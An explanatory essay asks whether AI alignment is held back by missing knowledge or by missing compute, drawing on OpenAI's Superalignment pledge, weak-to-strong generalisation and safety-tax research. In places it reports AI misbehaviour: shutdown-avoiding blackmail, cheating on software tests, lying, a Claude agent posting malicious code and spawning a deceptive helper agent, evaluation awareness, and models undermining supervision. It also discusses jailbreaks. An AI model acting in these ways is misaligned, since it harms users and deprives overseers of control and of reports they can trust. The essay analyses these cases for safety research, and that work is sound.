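# Is AI alignment held back by missing knowledge or by missing resources?

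## What it means to say that alignment is short of knowledge

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It concerns what a system aims at, not how capable it is. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, made this distinction in a 2019 talk, posted online as *ai alignment landscape*, in which alignment and competence are separate branches of the problem of making AI go well. A model that writes faulty software because the task is too hard for it lacks competence, while one that could have written the software correctly but tampers with the tests instead is misaligned.

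Researchers disagree about why AI alignment remains unsolved. Some think that AI companies have usable methods but lack the time, money and computing power to apply them properly, because a competitor would overtake any company that tried. Others think that nobody has a method that would work on systems far more capable than people, so even a company with ample time and money would have no adequate method to apply. The disagreement matters for proposals to set up a joint project, in which several countries or companies would share a single AI development effort instead of competing. Supporters often say that such a project could be more careful, but how much that would help depends on whether it would have adequate methods to apply.

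### The alignment tax

The usual name for the price of care is the alignment tax: the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. The word "tax" is a little misleading, as LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in that discussion forum's glossary, explains, because the cost includes developers' time, additional computing power and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. The entry's editors expect the truth to lie somewhere between. (Some safety training on existing models costs little or even improves them, though these are models whose work people can still check.)

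Christiano distinguishes between paying the tax and reducing it, as summarised in the entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Paying it means persuading individual developers to bear the cost or arranging for groups of them to bear it together. Reducing it means favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align. This is research, so by definition it takes new knowledge. Paying the tax takes willingness and a budget, but however much a developer is willing to spend, it can only pay for a method that exists.

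Competition makes the tax harder to bear. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models rival laboratories mathematically. In the model, a lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier and improves its odds of winning the market, but it counts only its own share of a danger that falls on everyone. As an example with invented numbers, imagine that four labs share a danger equally, and that a month of extra testing at one of them would reduce the total expected harm by 100 units but lose that lab 40 units' worth of lead. The testing is worthwhile for the four together, but the lab skips it because its own share of the benefit is only 25. If the four merged into one project, that project would do the testing, because it would count the full 100 and most of the 40 would disappear with no rival left to take the lead.

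OpenAI shares this worry with the labs' critics. Its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about a race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between states would leave fewer people, less money and less time for safety research, and could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

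Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a January 2026 proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill, calls for at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across all cognitive work). The monopoly would let the developer slow down at the most dangerous stage, and MacAskill thinks even pauses of a few months each could be very valuable. Cotton-Barratt (2024), *AI safety tax dynamics*, similarly argues that coordination between labs or countries might help us bear a high alignment tax, provided that the coordination is in place before the tax peaks. The most ambitious version of the argument for a joint project is that, with no rivals, it could bear any alignment tax because being cautious would not make it fall behind.

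### The objection

The phrase "any tax whatever" assumes that some amount would be enough. Suppose instead that no known procedure, at any expense, produces an aligned system much more capable than its supervisors. The project can then buy more of the existing methods, but these may fail just when the system becomes more capable than its supervisors. It can hire more researchers, but if nobody can tell a real advance from an apparent one, they will produce more papers and perhaps no more safety. The spending may even do harm, because a project that has spent heavily on precautions will more easily believe it has taken enough.

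*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect failure, is the classic source for this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and writes that we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that actually work. He compares these ideas to the ReLU, a function used inside neural networks that keeps a number if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. For decades most networks used a more complicated function, the sigmoid, which passed training signals badly through many layers. The ReLU works much better and takes very little computation, but the field went without it for decades because people had not found and tested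 the idea.

The second half of Yudkowsky's case is that alignment researchers lack the unlimited retries through which science normally finds such ideas. He thinks people would solve alignment if they had those retries and a hundred years. But he expects a sufficiently capable misaligned system to kill everyone, so the first attempt at that level has to succeed. Weaker systems provide some practice, but he doubts that it is enough. One dangerous behaviour is deliberately looking aligned to deceive the developers. If that behaviour emerges at about the average point among the problems that appear as systems improve, then roughly half of the problems of superintelligence will appear only after it does, when researchers can no longer trust what they observe.

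On this view, more money would do little to help. Yudkowsky puts this most bluntly in the edition of the list that MIRI last updated in May 2025, where he writes that the field cannot recognise real progress and that a billion dollars put into it would yield "mostly noise". He also doesn't think that agreement among the big developers would remove the difficulty. He argues that holding back together would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere, because weaker actors would eventually be able to build the same thing.

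Yudkowsky offers arguments and analogies but no measurements. The ReLU story also supports his case less clearly than he suggests. It shows that a missing idea can hold a field back even when using the idea takes few resources. It does not show that ten times as many researchers would have taken just as long to find it, and someone would need to know that before dismissing a well-funded joint project.

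The central claim is still widely held. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, hosted the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told the audience that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that we do not know how to make sure it stays under control. He compared the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult, except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. Christiano, who gave the lectures, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He and Hinton now describe it as a temporary patch, because it rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from wanting to help. Christiano opened by saying that there is a high risk of an AI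 takeover within three years, and called this his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

A takeover forecast depends on many things, including politics and the speed of progress, so it is weak evidence about knowledge in particular. Christiano was more specific in a podcast interview published on 16 November. He thinks better grading of models' work and fixes for cheating should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. As his interviewer, Patel (2026), summarizes it in *Paul Christiano*, the hope is that AI systems will work out the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving.

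This position is milder than Yudkowsky's. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 78% (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). Independence is a generous assumption, because approaches that all rely on people judging a model's behaviour would tend to fail together. A developer would also have to know which of the three had worked. More importantly, the two positions differ on where the missing knowledge might come from. Christiano's hope relies on AI labour, which developers can get more of by using more computing power.

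### Binding constraints

Economists call an input a binding constraint when a shortage of it limits the result, so that adding more of the other inputs changes little. For example, a baker who has only enough flour for two loaves can't bake more bread by buying another oven.

Let K stand for knowledge of how to align a system, R for the resources available to do it, and S for the safety that results, all on the same arbitrary scale. If each is useless without the other, safety is the smaller of the two:

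S = min(K, R)

If knowledge (K) is 2 and resources (R) are 10, safety is 2. Doubling resources to 20 leaves safety at 2, but increasing knowledge to 3 raises safety to 3. Anyone who believes alignment works this way should be unimpressed by a project whose main advantage is more resources.

Now let resources produce knowledge. Suppose that the project spends an amount s on research, that every unit spent adds c units of knowledge, and that the rest goes on applying what it knows. Then

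S = min(2 + cs, R − s)

and the best division makes the two terms equal, which gives S = (2 + cR) / (1 + c). If c is one third, a project with R = 10 should spend 6 on research and gets a safety of 4. A project with R = 20 should spend 13.5 and gets 6.5. Doubling the resources now helps a good deal, although knowledge was the scarce input at the start and nobody has changed that assumption. If c is only one hundredth, the same doubling moves safety from about 2.08 to 2.18.

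So a lack of knowledge does not by itself imply that more resources would not help. The objection also needs c to be close to zero, as Yudkowsky claims in his remark about a billion dollars. But even if c is well above zero, the affordability argument can fail if the danger requires a minimum level of safety. If a superhuman system requires a safety of 8, the project with 20 units reaches only 6.5 and still fails, despite its extra spending.

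Resources can often substitute for knowledge a little, but the formula also assumes they never can, which favours the objection. A developer who does not understand why a model misbehaves can still pay for more reviewers, give the model fewer permissions, or have three other models check each action. If safety were K multiplied by R, doubling R would double safety at any level of knowledge. Existing models probably fall between the two formulas. The objection is strongest for systems whose work no number of reviewers could judge.

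### Applying, searching and waiting

A developer that no longer has to race can use the resources it saves in three ways. It can apply known safety methods more, with longer safety training, more testing and more monitoring. It can search for new methods, using human researchers or AI agents. It can also wait, delaying more capable systems. Different things may limit how much each one helps, and different evidence is relevant to each.

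| Use of resources | Evidence that resources are the limit | Evidence that knowledge is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Applying | Safety keeps rising as developers spend more on the same method, and the gain holds against new attacks and on stronger models | Gains level off, or vanish on problems that the method's designers did not foresee |
| Searching | More staff, compute or AI agents yield methods that work outside the original experiment | Output grows, but the results do not transfer, or experts cannot tell which of them are right |
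| Waiting | Developers use the time to finish work they already knew how to do | Developers finish every known check and still cannot say whether the next system would be safe |

Searching is the hardest of these to judge, because people disagree about the test of success. A count of papers, or a higher score on a benchmark that the researchers chose, is consistent with both missing knowledge and missing resources. A result would distinguish the two if it held on a model its inventors had not used, when somebody could have predicted that it would fail.

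Waiting differs from the other two because a shortage of knowledge can be a reason to wait. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deployment as safe only while a developer's safety range, the highest capability it can handle safely, is above its capability frontier, the highest capability it has built or deployed so far. A developer that cannot extend the range can still hold the frontier where it is, which requires no theory of alignment. Waiting also gives AI systems more time to contribute to safety research. If development runs twice as fast, systems at any given level of capability have half as long to contribute before their successors replace them.

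The objection is therefore much stronger against a joint project that plans to build superhuman AI on schedule, with a generous safety budget, than against one that would stop if applying and searching failed, because the first depends more on their success. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes up the possibility of failure for a project under direct US government control. The first priority it lists is to assess continuously whether the project is on track to solve alignment. The value of that assessment depends on somebody having the authority to act on a bad answer.

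Some calls for delay, however, are not evidence about alignment. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that his reason is weak security, which could let an adversary steal the methods and race ahead just when the companies wanted to slow down. Christiano estimates that fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. This is a reason to wait while people do work they already know how to do, and it would hold even if alignment were well understood.

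### Which systems the objection is about

People who argue about whether we know how to align AI often have different kinds of AI in mind. Experts can usually find the mistakes today's models make, and developers can retrain the models and try again. Superhuman AI here means AI so much more capable than people that experts cannot judge its work directly.

Even today's models are imperfectly aligned. According to Field, Christiano's example in Toronto was a Claude agent made by the AI company Anthropic. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the agent posted malicious code to a public software site, then created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and helped persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. The incident is alarming, but people discovered it, so developers know what to train against. More resources for monitoring and retraining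 could plausibly make such incidents rarer. But the example doesn't show that more resources would help with a system whose deceptions nobody would discover.

One of the main disputes is over how much the good behaviour of current models should reassure anyone. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, notes that this was a crux between the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in a November 2026 debate. Most current AIs seem fairly nice, and the two disagreed about what this implies about future AIs that far exceed humanity in number and ability. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that it implies little, because developers have to train models where failure is survivable, the resulting behaviour must then carry over to conditions where failure is not survivable, and problems patched at a lower level of capability may return at a higher one.

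He does accept that researchers could bring out some of the later problems early, in weak systems, and study them there. For this to be enough, they would have to foresee all of the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work in stronger systems. Complete success is therefore a demanding standard, but partial success also helps, because each problem solved in a weak model by a method that carries over is one fewer to get right on the first attempt.

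## OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It would use models that people could still check to work out how to align models too advanced for people to check. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, set out the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and were to lead the team.

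The team's leaders acknowledged that OpenAI had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI, and that existing techniques would not scale to one because people could not supervise it reliably. But they thought a concentrated effort could find the missing methods. If OpenAI had kept its pledge, it would have tested fairly directly whether more resources can produce the knowledge that alignment lacks.

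### The plan

The team wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of compute. AI would produce most of the new knowledge, as Christiano hoped, but people would have to align the first automated researcher themselves.

The team had two ideas for the training method this required. One was to have AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, which is called scalable oversight. The other was to study how models apply what they learn on tasks people can check to tasks people can't. After training a system, the team would search it automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns in its internal workings. Finally, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods caught the worst of them.

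In a footnote, Sutskever and Leike wrote that to succeed they would have to find a method that worked and also persuade other researchers in machine learning and AI safety that it did. This requirement partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that the field cannot recognise real progress.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after ten months. That month, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests.

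OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether this meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that the team received less computing power than OpenAI had pledged. In passages from their article quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it say that it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point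 because the commitment had never been realistic.

The 1–2% and the 20% may be shares of different totals. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, while the 1–2% seems to be a share of what it had later. If, for illustration, OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and 200 by the following spring, a team with 2% of the larger total would have 4 units. That would be a fifth of what it was due if the promise meant 20 units a year, but most of it if the promise meant 5 a year. Kahn's sources did not think the shortfall was a matter of definition, and old chips would make it worse, but the pledge is so loosely defined that it is hard for anyone outside the company to check.

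OpenAI has said little in reply, and it did not answer Kahn's request for comment. The denial that thezvi quotes addresses only the researchers' belief that the company was reserving better chips for work that made money, not the 1–2% figure. According to Tech Brew, a business newsletter, when *The New Yorker* asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

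Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the shortage was partly a chance result of office politics. The other source's account fits better with Murati's remark that the promise had never been realistic.

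Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's formal departure in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and described an approach that relied much more on rigorous testing of models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. They may have refused the chips partly because they doubted the team's kind of research, and not only because OpenAI needed them for products.

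### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. Nobody can yet test this with people supervising superhuman AI, so a small model stood in for the people and a large one for the superhuman AI.

They first trained a small model on a task using correct answers, and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The second result is the weak-to-strong performance and the third is the ceiling. The share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the large model covers is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

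PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained on the small one's labels reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes cost it nothing. (Anthropic also used the measure in its 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers.)

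According to Burns and colleagues, a large model can do better than the labels it learned from because it has already learned a great deal from the text it trained on, so the labels need only point it to the right task. Imagine a small model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative but misreads sarcasm. A larger model that handles sarcasm well may learn from the small model's labels that the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion, without copying the mistakes.

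The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task: answering yes-or-no questions from 22 language benchmarks, finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers people will prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so reward modelling is the closest of the three to how they align models in practice.

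| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | With the smallest teacher and largest student, a rise from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | A clear improvement from training through models of intermediate size |
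| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | A rise of roughly 10 to 20 points from extra training on the text of the conversations |

The addition that worked so well on the language benchmarks changed the training objective. Ordinary training penalises the large model whenever its answer differs from its teacher's label. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for being confident in its own answer, even when the label is different. With this change, GPT-4 trained by a model at about the level of GPT-2 performed close to GPT-3.5. But the term slightly worsened results for smaller students, and none of the team's methods worked consistently across all three kinds of task.

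The large models also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the wrong labels more closely. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language benchmarks and 5 on reward modelling. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for work that people can't judge. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical study, identifies similar main limits: the quality of the weak teacher and a training objective that leads the student to overfit to the teacher's labels.

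### How far the analogy goes

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic about superhuman AI. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. When people train such a model, it may learn to give the answer a person would give. The large models in the experiments had no similar practice at imitating the small models that taught them, and the larger they were, the less they agreed with their teachers' errors.

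The other reason is that GPT-4 had probably seen many of the tasks before in some form, since people discuss simple science questions and their own preferences online. A superhuman model's most important abilities might not appear in any human text, and might be harder to bring out. In one small check on this, the team used AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, to supervise a newer model that had learned from images without any labels, and the newer model still did much better than AlexNet. That helps a little, but recognising objects in pictures is very different from judging a plan that no expert understands.

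PGR also can't measure whether a model would undermine its supervision. In another footnote to the 2023 announcement, Sutskever and Leike warned that future models might be able to detect and undermine supervision during training. Burns and colleagues did not test a student that tried to do this. They measured how much ability a weak teacher could bring out of a strong model, but a model that can give the right answer can still withhold it.

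The work does count as new knowledge. The team kept GPT-4 and about half of the language benchmarks out of its experiments while developing the methods, so the improvement with GPT-4 did not come just from tuning the methods to that model. But GPT-4 belonged to the same family as the other models, and the results were weakest on reward modelling, where success would have mattered most for alignment. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human supervision would not be enough and that aligning superhuman models would take "qualitatively new techniques".

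More compute might not have changed this result. The paper lists low cost among the method's advantages, because researchers can use any pair of weaker and stronger models and don't have to wait for people to label anything. But Kahn's source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn's article does not describe those ideas, so readers cannot judge how promising they were.

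### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever's next company looks at first like a better test. He founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Safe superintelligence was to be its only product. Its researchers therefore should not have had to compete with a chatbot business for chips, as the Superalignment team did.

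SSI has not been short of money either. By July 2025 it had raised over $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. That month Sutskever told staff and investors, in a message posted by SSI (2025), that the company had the compute and the team and that "we know what to do". A year later the chipmaker Nvidia made a further investment, which SSI said would give it ten times as much compute within twelve months. SSI's stated reason was that its research was now "worth scaling", according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Neither company disclosed the sum, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at about $5 billion and SSI's staff at just over 50.

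According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, SSI had still published no research in late August 2026, more than two years after its founding, and for most of that time its website had held little beyond a short mission statement and a jobs link. An investor expected a first model within days, but later news coverage shows no sign of a launch.

SSI's silence is weak evidence of whether it has made progress. A company might publish nothing because it has found nothing, or because it doesn't want competitors to copy something valuable. Outsiders can't tell how much of SSI's research is about alignment. Globes reports speculation that SSI's advance is a model that keeps learning after training by updating its internal settings as it reads. That would mainly be an advance in capability, and the AI experts Globes cites were not at all certain that SSI had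 built a safer model. Unpublished work also can't meet the standard Sutskever set in 2023, that a solution has to convince the machine learning and safety community.

SSI also faces competition, even though it has no products. CTech mentions reports that Meta tried to buy the company in 2025 and then hired Gross, and Globes describes investors pressing for visible progress towards a launch.

### Was the team short of ideas or of chips?

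The Superalignment team lacked both knowledge and resources. Its founders said at the outset that they had no method for aligning superintelligent AI, and its main paper ended with a call for new techniques. The team also lacked the chips it had expected to use to look for them.

In the earlier formula, the pledge would have raised s, the amount spent on research, and the results would have helped to estimate c, the knowledge gained per unit spent. Since OpenAI never spent the promised amount, we can learn very little about c from the episode. The team's failure to solve alignment isn't evidence that the 20% would have been wasted, but we also can't assume that the missing chips would have produced a solution. Even with all the promised computing power, ten months would have been a short trial of a four-year plan.

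The episode is better evidence about how a developer divides its computing power. OpenAI had the chips and used them for other things. A joint project would have no rival products, which should weaken one reason for refusing requests for compute. Its leaders could still prefer to test current models or build the next one sooner. If the project promised a share of its compute to alignment research, the promise would need to specify the number and type of chips and the delivery date, and someone other than the executives who wanted those chips would need the power to enforce it.

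## Safety training that costs little or improves the model

The Superalignment team wanted a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Many safety methods that AI companies use today need far less, and some make models more useful. If this were true of alignment in general, companies would have little reason to skimp on safety, and a joint project's larger budget would add little.

### Training from human feedback

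The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped invent. Developers start with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. If someone asks a base model how to treat a burn, it may give good advice, or it may add five more medical questions, because web pages with one such question often contain others.

Developers change this in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, in which they shape its behaviour. They usually begin by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written. Then the model produces several answers to the same request, people choose the one they prefer, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a common rule links the scores to the choices:

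P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the rule predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. In the last step, the main model answers many new requests, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the earlier model, because optimizing the score without limit tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

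People who compare a model's answers prefer ones that deal with the request and mark down insults and dangerous instructions, so training on their ratings makes the model both more useful and better behaved. The base model already has much of the knowledge this requires, so the training mainly has to get the model to use it.

### The argument for a negative tax

Under the usual definition, the best possible alignment tax is zero. In 2024 some alignment researchers argued that the tax could be negative, meaning that a safety method could make a model more capable. Their main example was GPT-4, which became both more useful and less likely to produce harmful text after RLHF. The leading labs had all adopted RLHF, probably because they could not compete without it. The researchers also cited OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step, which did better both on hard problems and on a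 demanding test of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

If a safety method had a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improved the model, even a company that cared only about profit would want to use it. Nobody would need a treaty or a regulator to make companies adopt it.

Others had already argued that alignment taxes are less common than people think. RLHF greatly narrows the range of text a model is likely to produce, but a much larger share of that text is useful. Developers could also give up some dangerous abilities at almost no commercial cost, since nobody today would pay extra for, say, a system that plans billions of years ahead. And a small tax is prohibitive only in a fiercely competitive market, whereas a few large, cautious companies might accept it. This last point depends on competition staying mild, which people who worry about a race deny.

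The GPT-4 example is limited because RLHF trains a model both to answer requests and to refuse some of them, and the comparison with the base model measures both effects at once. To isolate the effect of training it to refuse, one would compare GPT-4 with a model trained in the same way by people who rewarded only helpfulness. If the base model scored 40 on a test of usefulness, the purely helpful model 72, and the helpful and harmless model 70, post-training as a whole would have added 30 points, but the safety part would have lowered the score by 2.

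RLHF can also damage particular skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried.

A more basic objection is that RLHF trains a model to avoid whatever people recognise as bad, so visible failures become rarer whether the model has become trustworthy or has learned which failures people notice. On this view, RLHF could appear to succeed with few resources while making the remaining problem harder to see.

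### Small amounts of data

Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, makes a more recent case for methods that need few resources in *Alignment is not solved*. Early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved worryingly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Early in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about this behavior to write an internal memo, which he now says aged badly.

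Anthropic tracks the problem with automated auditing. An AI agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. Another model then judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce agentic misalignment, the class of behaviour that includes the blackmail, Anthropic made some example answers, reinforcement learning tasks and artificial data for reward modelling. Leike writes that the rate of this misbehaviour was "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on.

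Models might have improved on alignment tests by learning to recognise them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic found that one dataset caused much of this awareness in Opus 4.5 and removed the dataset. The final model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned. Leike therefore guesses that awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, though he does not claim this for other companies' models.

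This is a developer's judgement of its own models, and the near-zero rate covers only one class of misbehaviour. The Claude agent in Christiano's Toronto example, which posted malicious code, misbehaved differently. Leike also calls the present "easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He considers aligning superhuman models an unsolved problem and reports little progress on hard tasks that lack clear criteria for success.

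In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, while the model was still learning to predict text. That text contains a lot of fiction and commentary about dangerous AI, and they suspected that models learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments), and varied only the material about AI. Then they gave each model scenarios with a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown.

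The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering most discussion of AI out of the training text reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the text, reduced it to 9%. On questions that the invented documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after post-training. When the prompt asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the invented documents.

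Training on the new documents lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks only slightly, from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47, depending on when the models were trained on them. Developers also would not have to retrain a model from the beginning. Models trained on the documents only in a final stage of one billion tokens chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time after post-training, nearly as good as the 13.2% for models trained on them throughout.

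Choosing between two written options is very different from working for hours with real tools, which models this small cannot do. The method also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Strangely, the models trained on extra documents about *misbehaving* AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model after post-training. The researchers have only a tentative explanation for this, so the method appears to work at low cost even though nobody understands it well yet.

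### The running cost of a safeguard

Some safeguards are separate from the model and cost money every time somebody uses it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes additional models that check requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help making chemical weapons. An early prototype resisted thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power.

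Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first full version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The engineers then tried a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, which more than halved successful attacks but added 50% to compute. In the final system, a check on the model's internal activity that needs very little compute screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifiers. This system adds about 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the accompanying paper, reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with the classifier that reads every exchange.

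The cheap version was also the most robust that Anthropic had tested. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak (a strategy that works across many different questions). In Christiano's terms, Anthropic reduced this tax through research instead of continuing to pay it. However, the classifiers mainly stop people from misusing a model, so we can infer little from their low cost about the cost of making a model pursue what its developers intend.

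### Losses in reasoning models

The largest measured losses of ability from safety training come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals. The training took ten minutes on eight chips. The share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, which is lower than the 40.8% it had scored before it learned to reason.

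In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) thought the damage might come from the style of the examples. Other models or people had written the refusals, so training on them pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. The researchers had the model rewrite each example in its own words, kept the original where the rewrite failed, and trained the model on the result. The table compares their results on a smaller model with those of Huang and colleagues. The two groups used the same test of harmful answers but different sets of reasoning tests.

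| Model and safety training | Reasoning accuracy, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, short refusals (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4% → 32.5% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| The same model, refusals with long reasoning | 63.4% → 56.3% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, short refusals (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8% → 18.5% | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| The same, reworded by the model | 57.8% → 48.7% | 55.1% → 1.9% |
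| 7 billion parameters, structured safety reasoning | 57.8% → 21.1% | 55.1% → 40.0% |
| The same, reworded by the model | 57.8% → 42.3% | 55.1% → 39.9% |

Rewording the short refusals recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Safety training can also lower accuracy without making a model safer. When Huang and colleagues trained a third model on the refusals with long reasoning, it lost eight points on a test of graduate-level science and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

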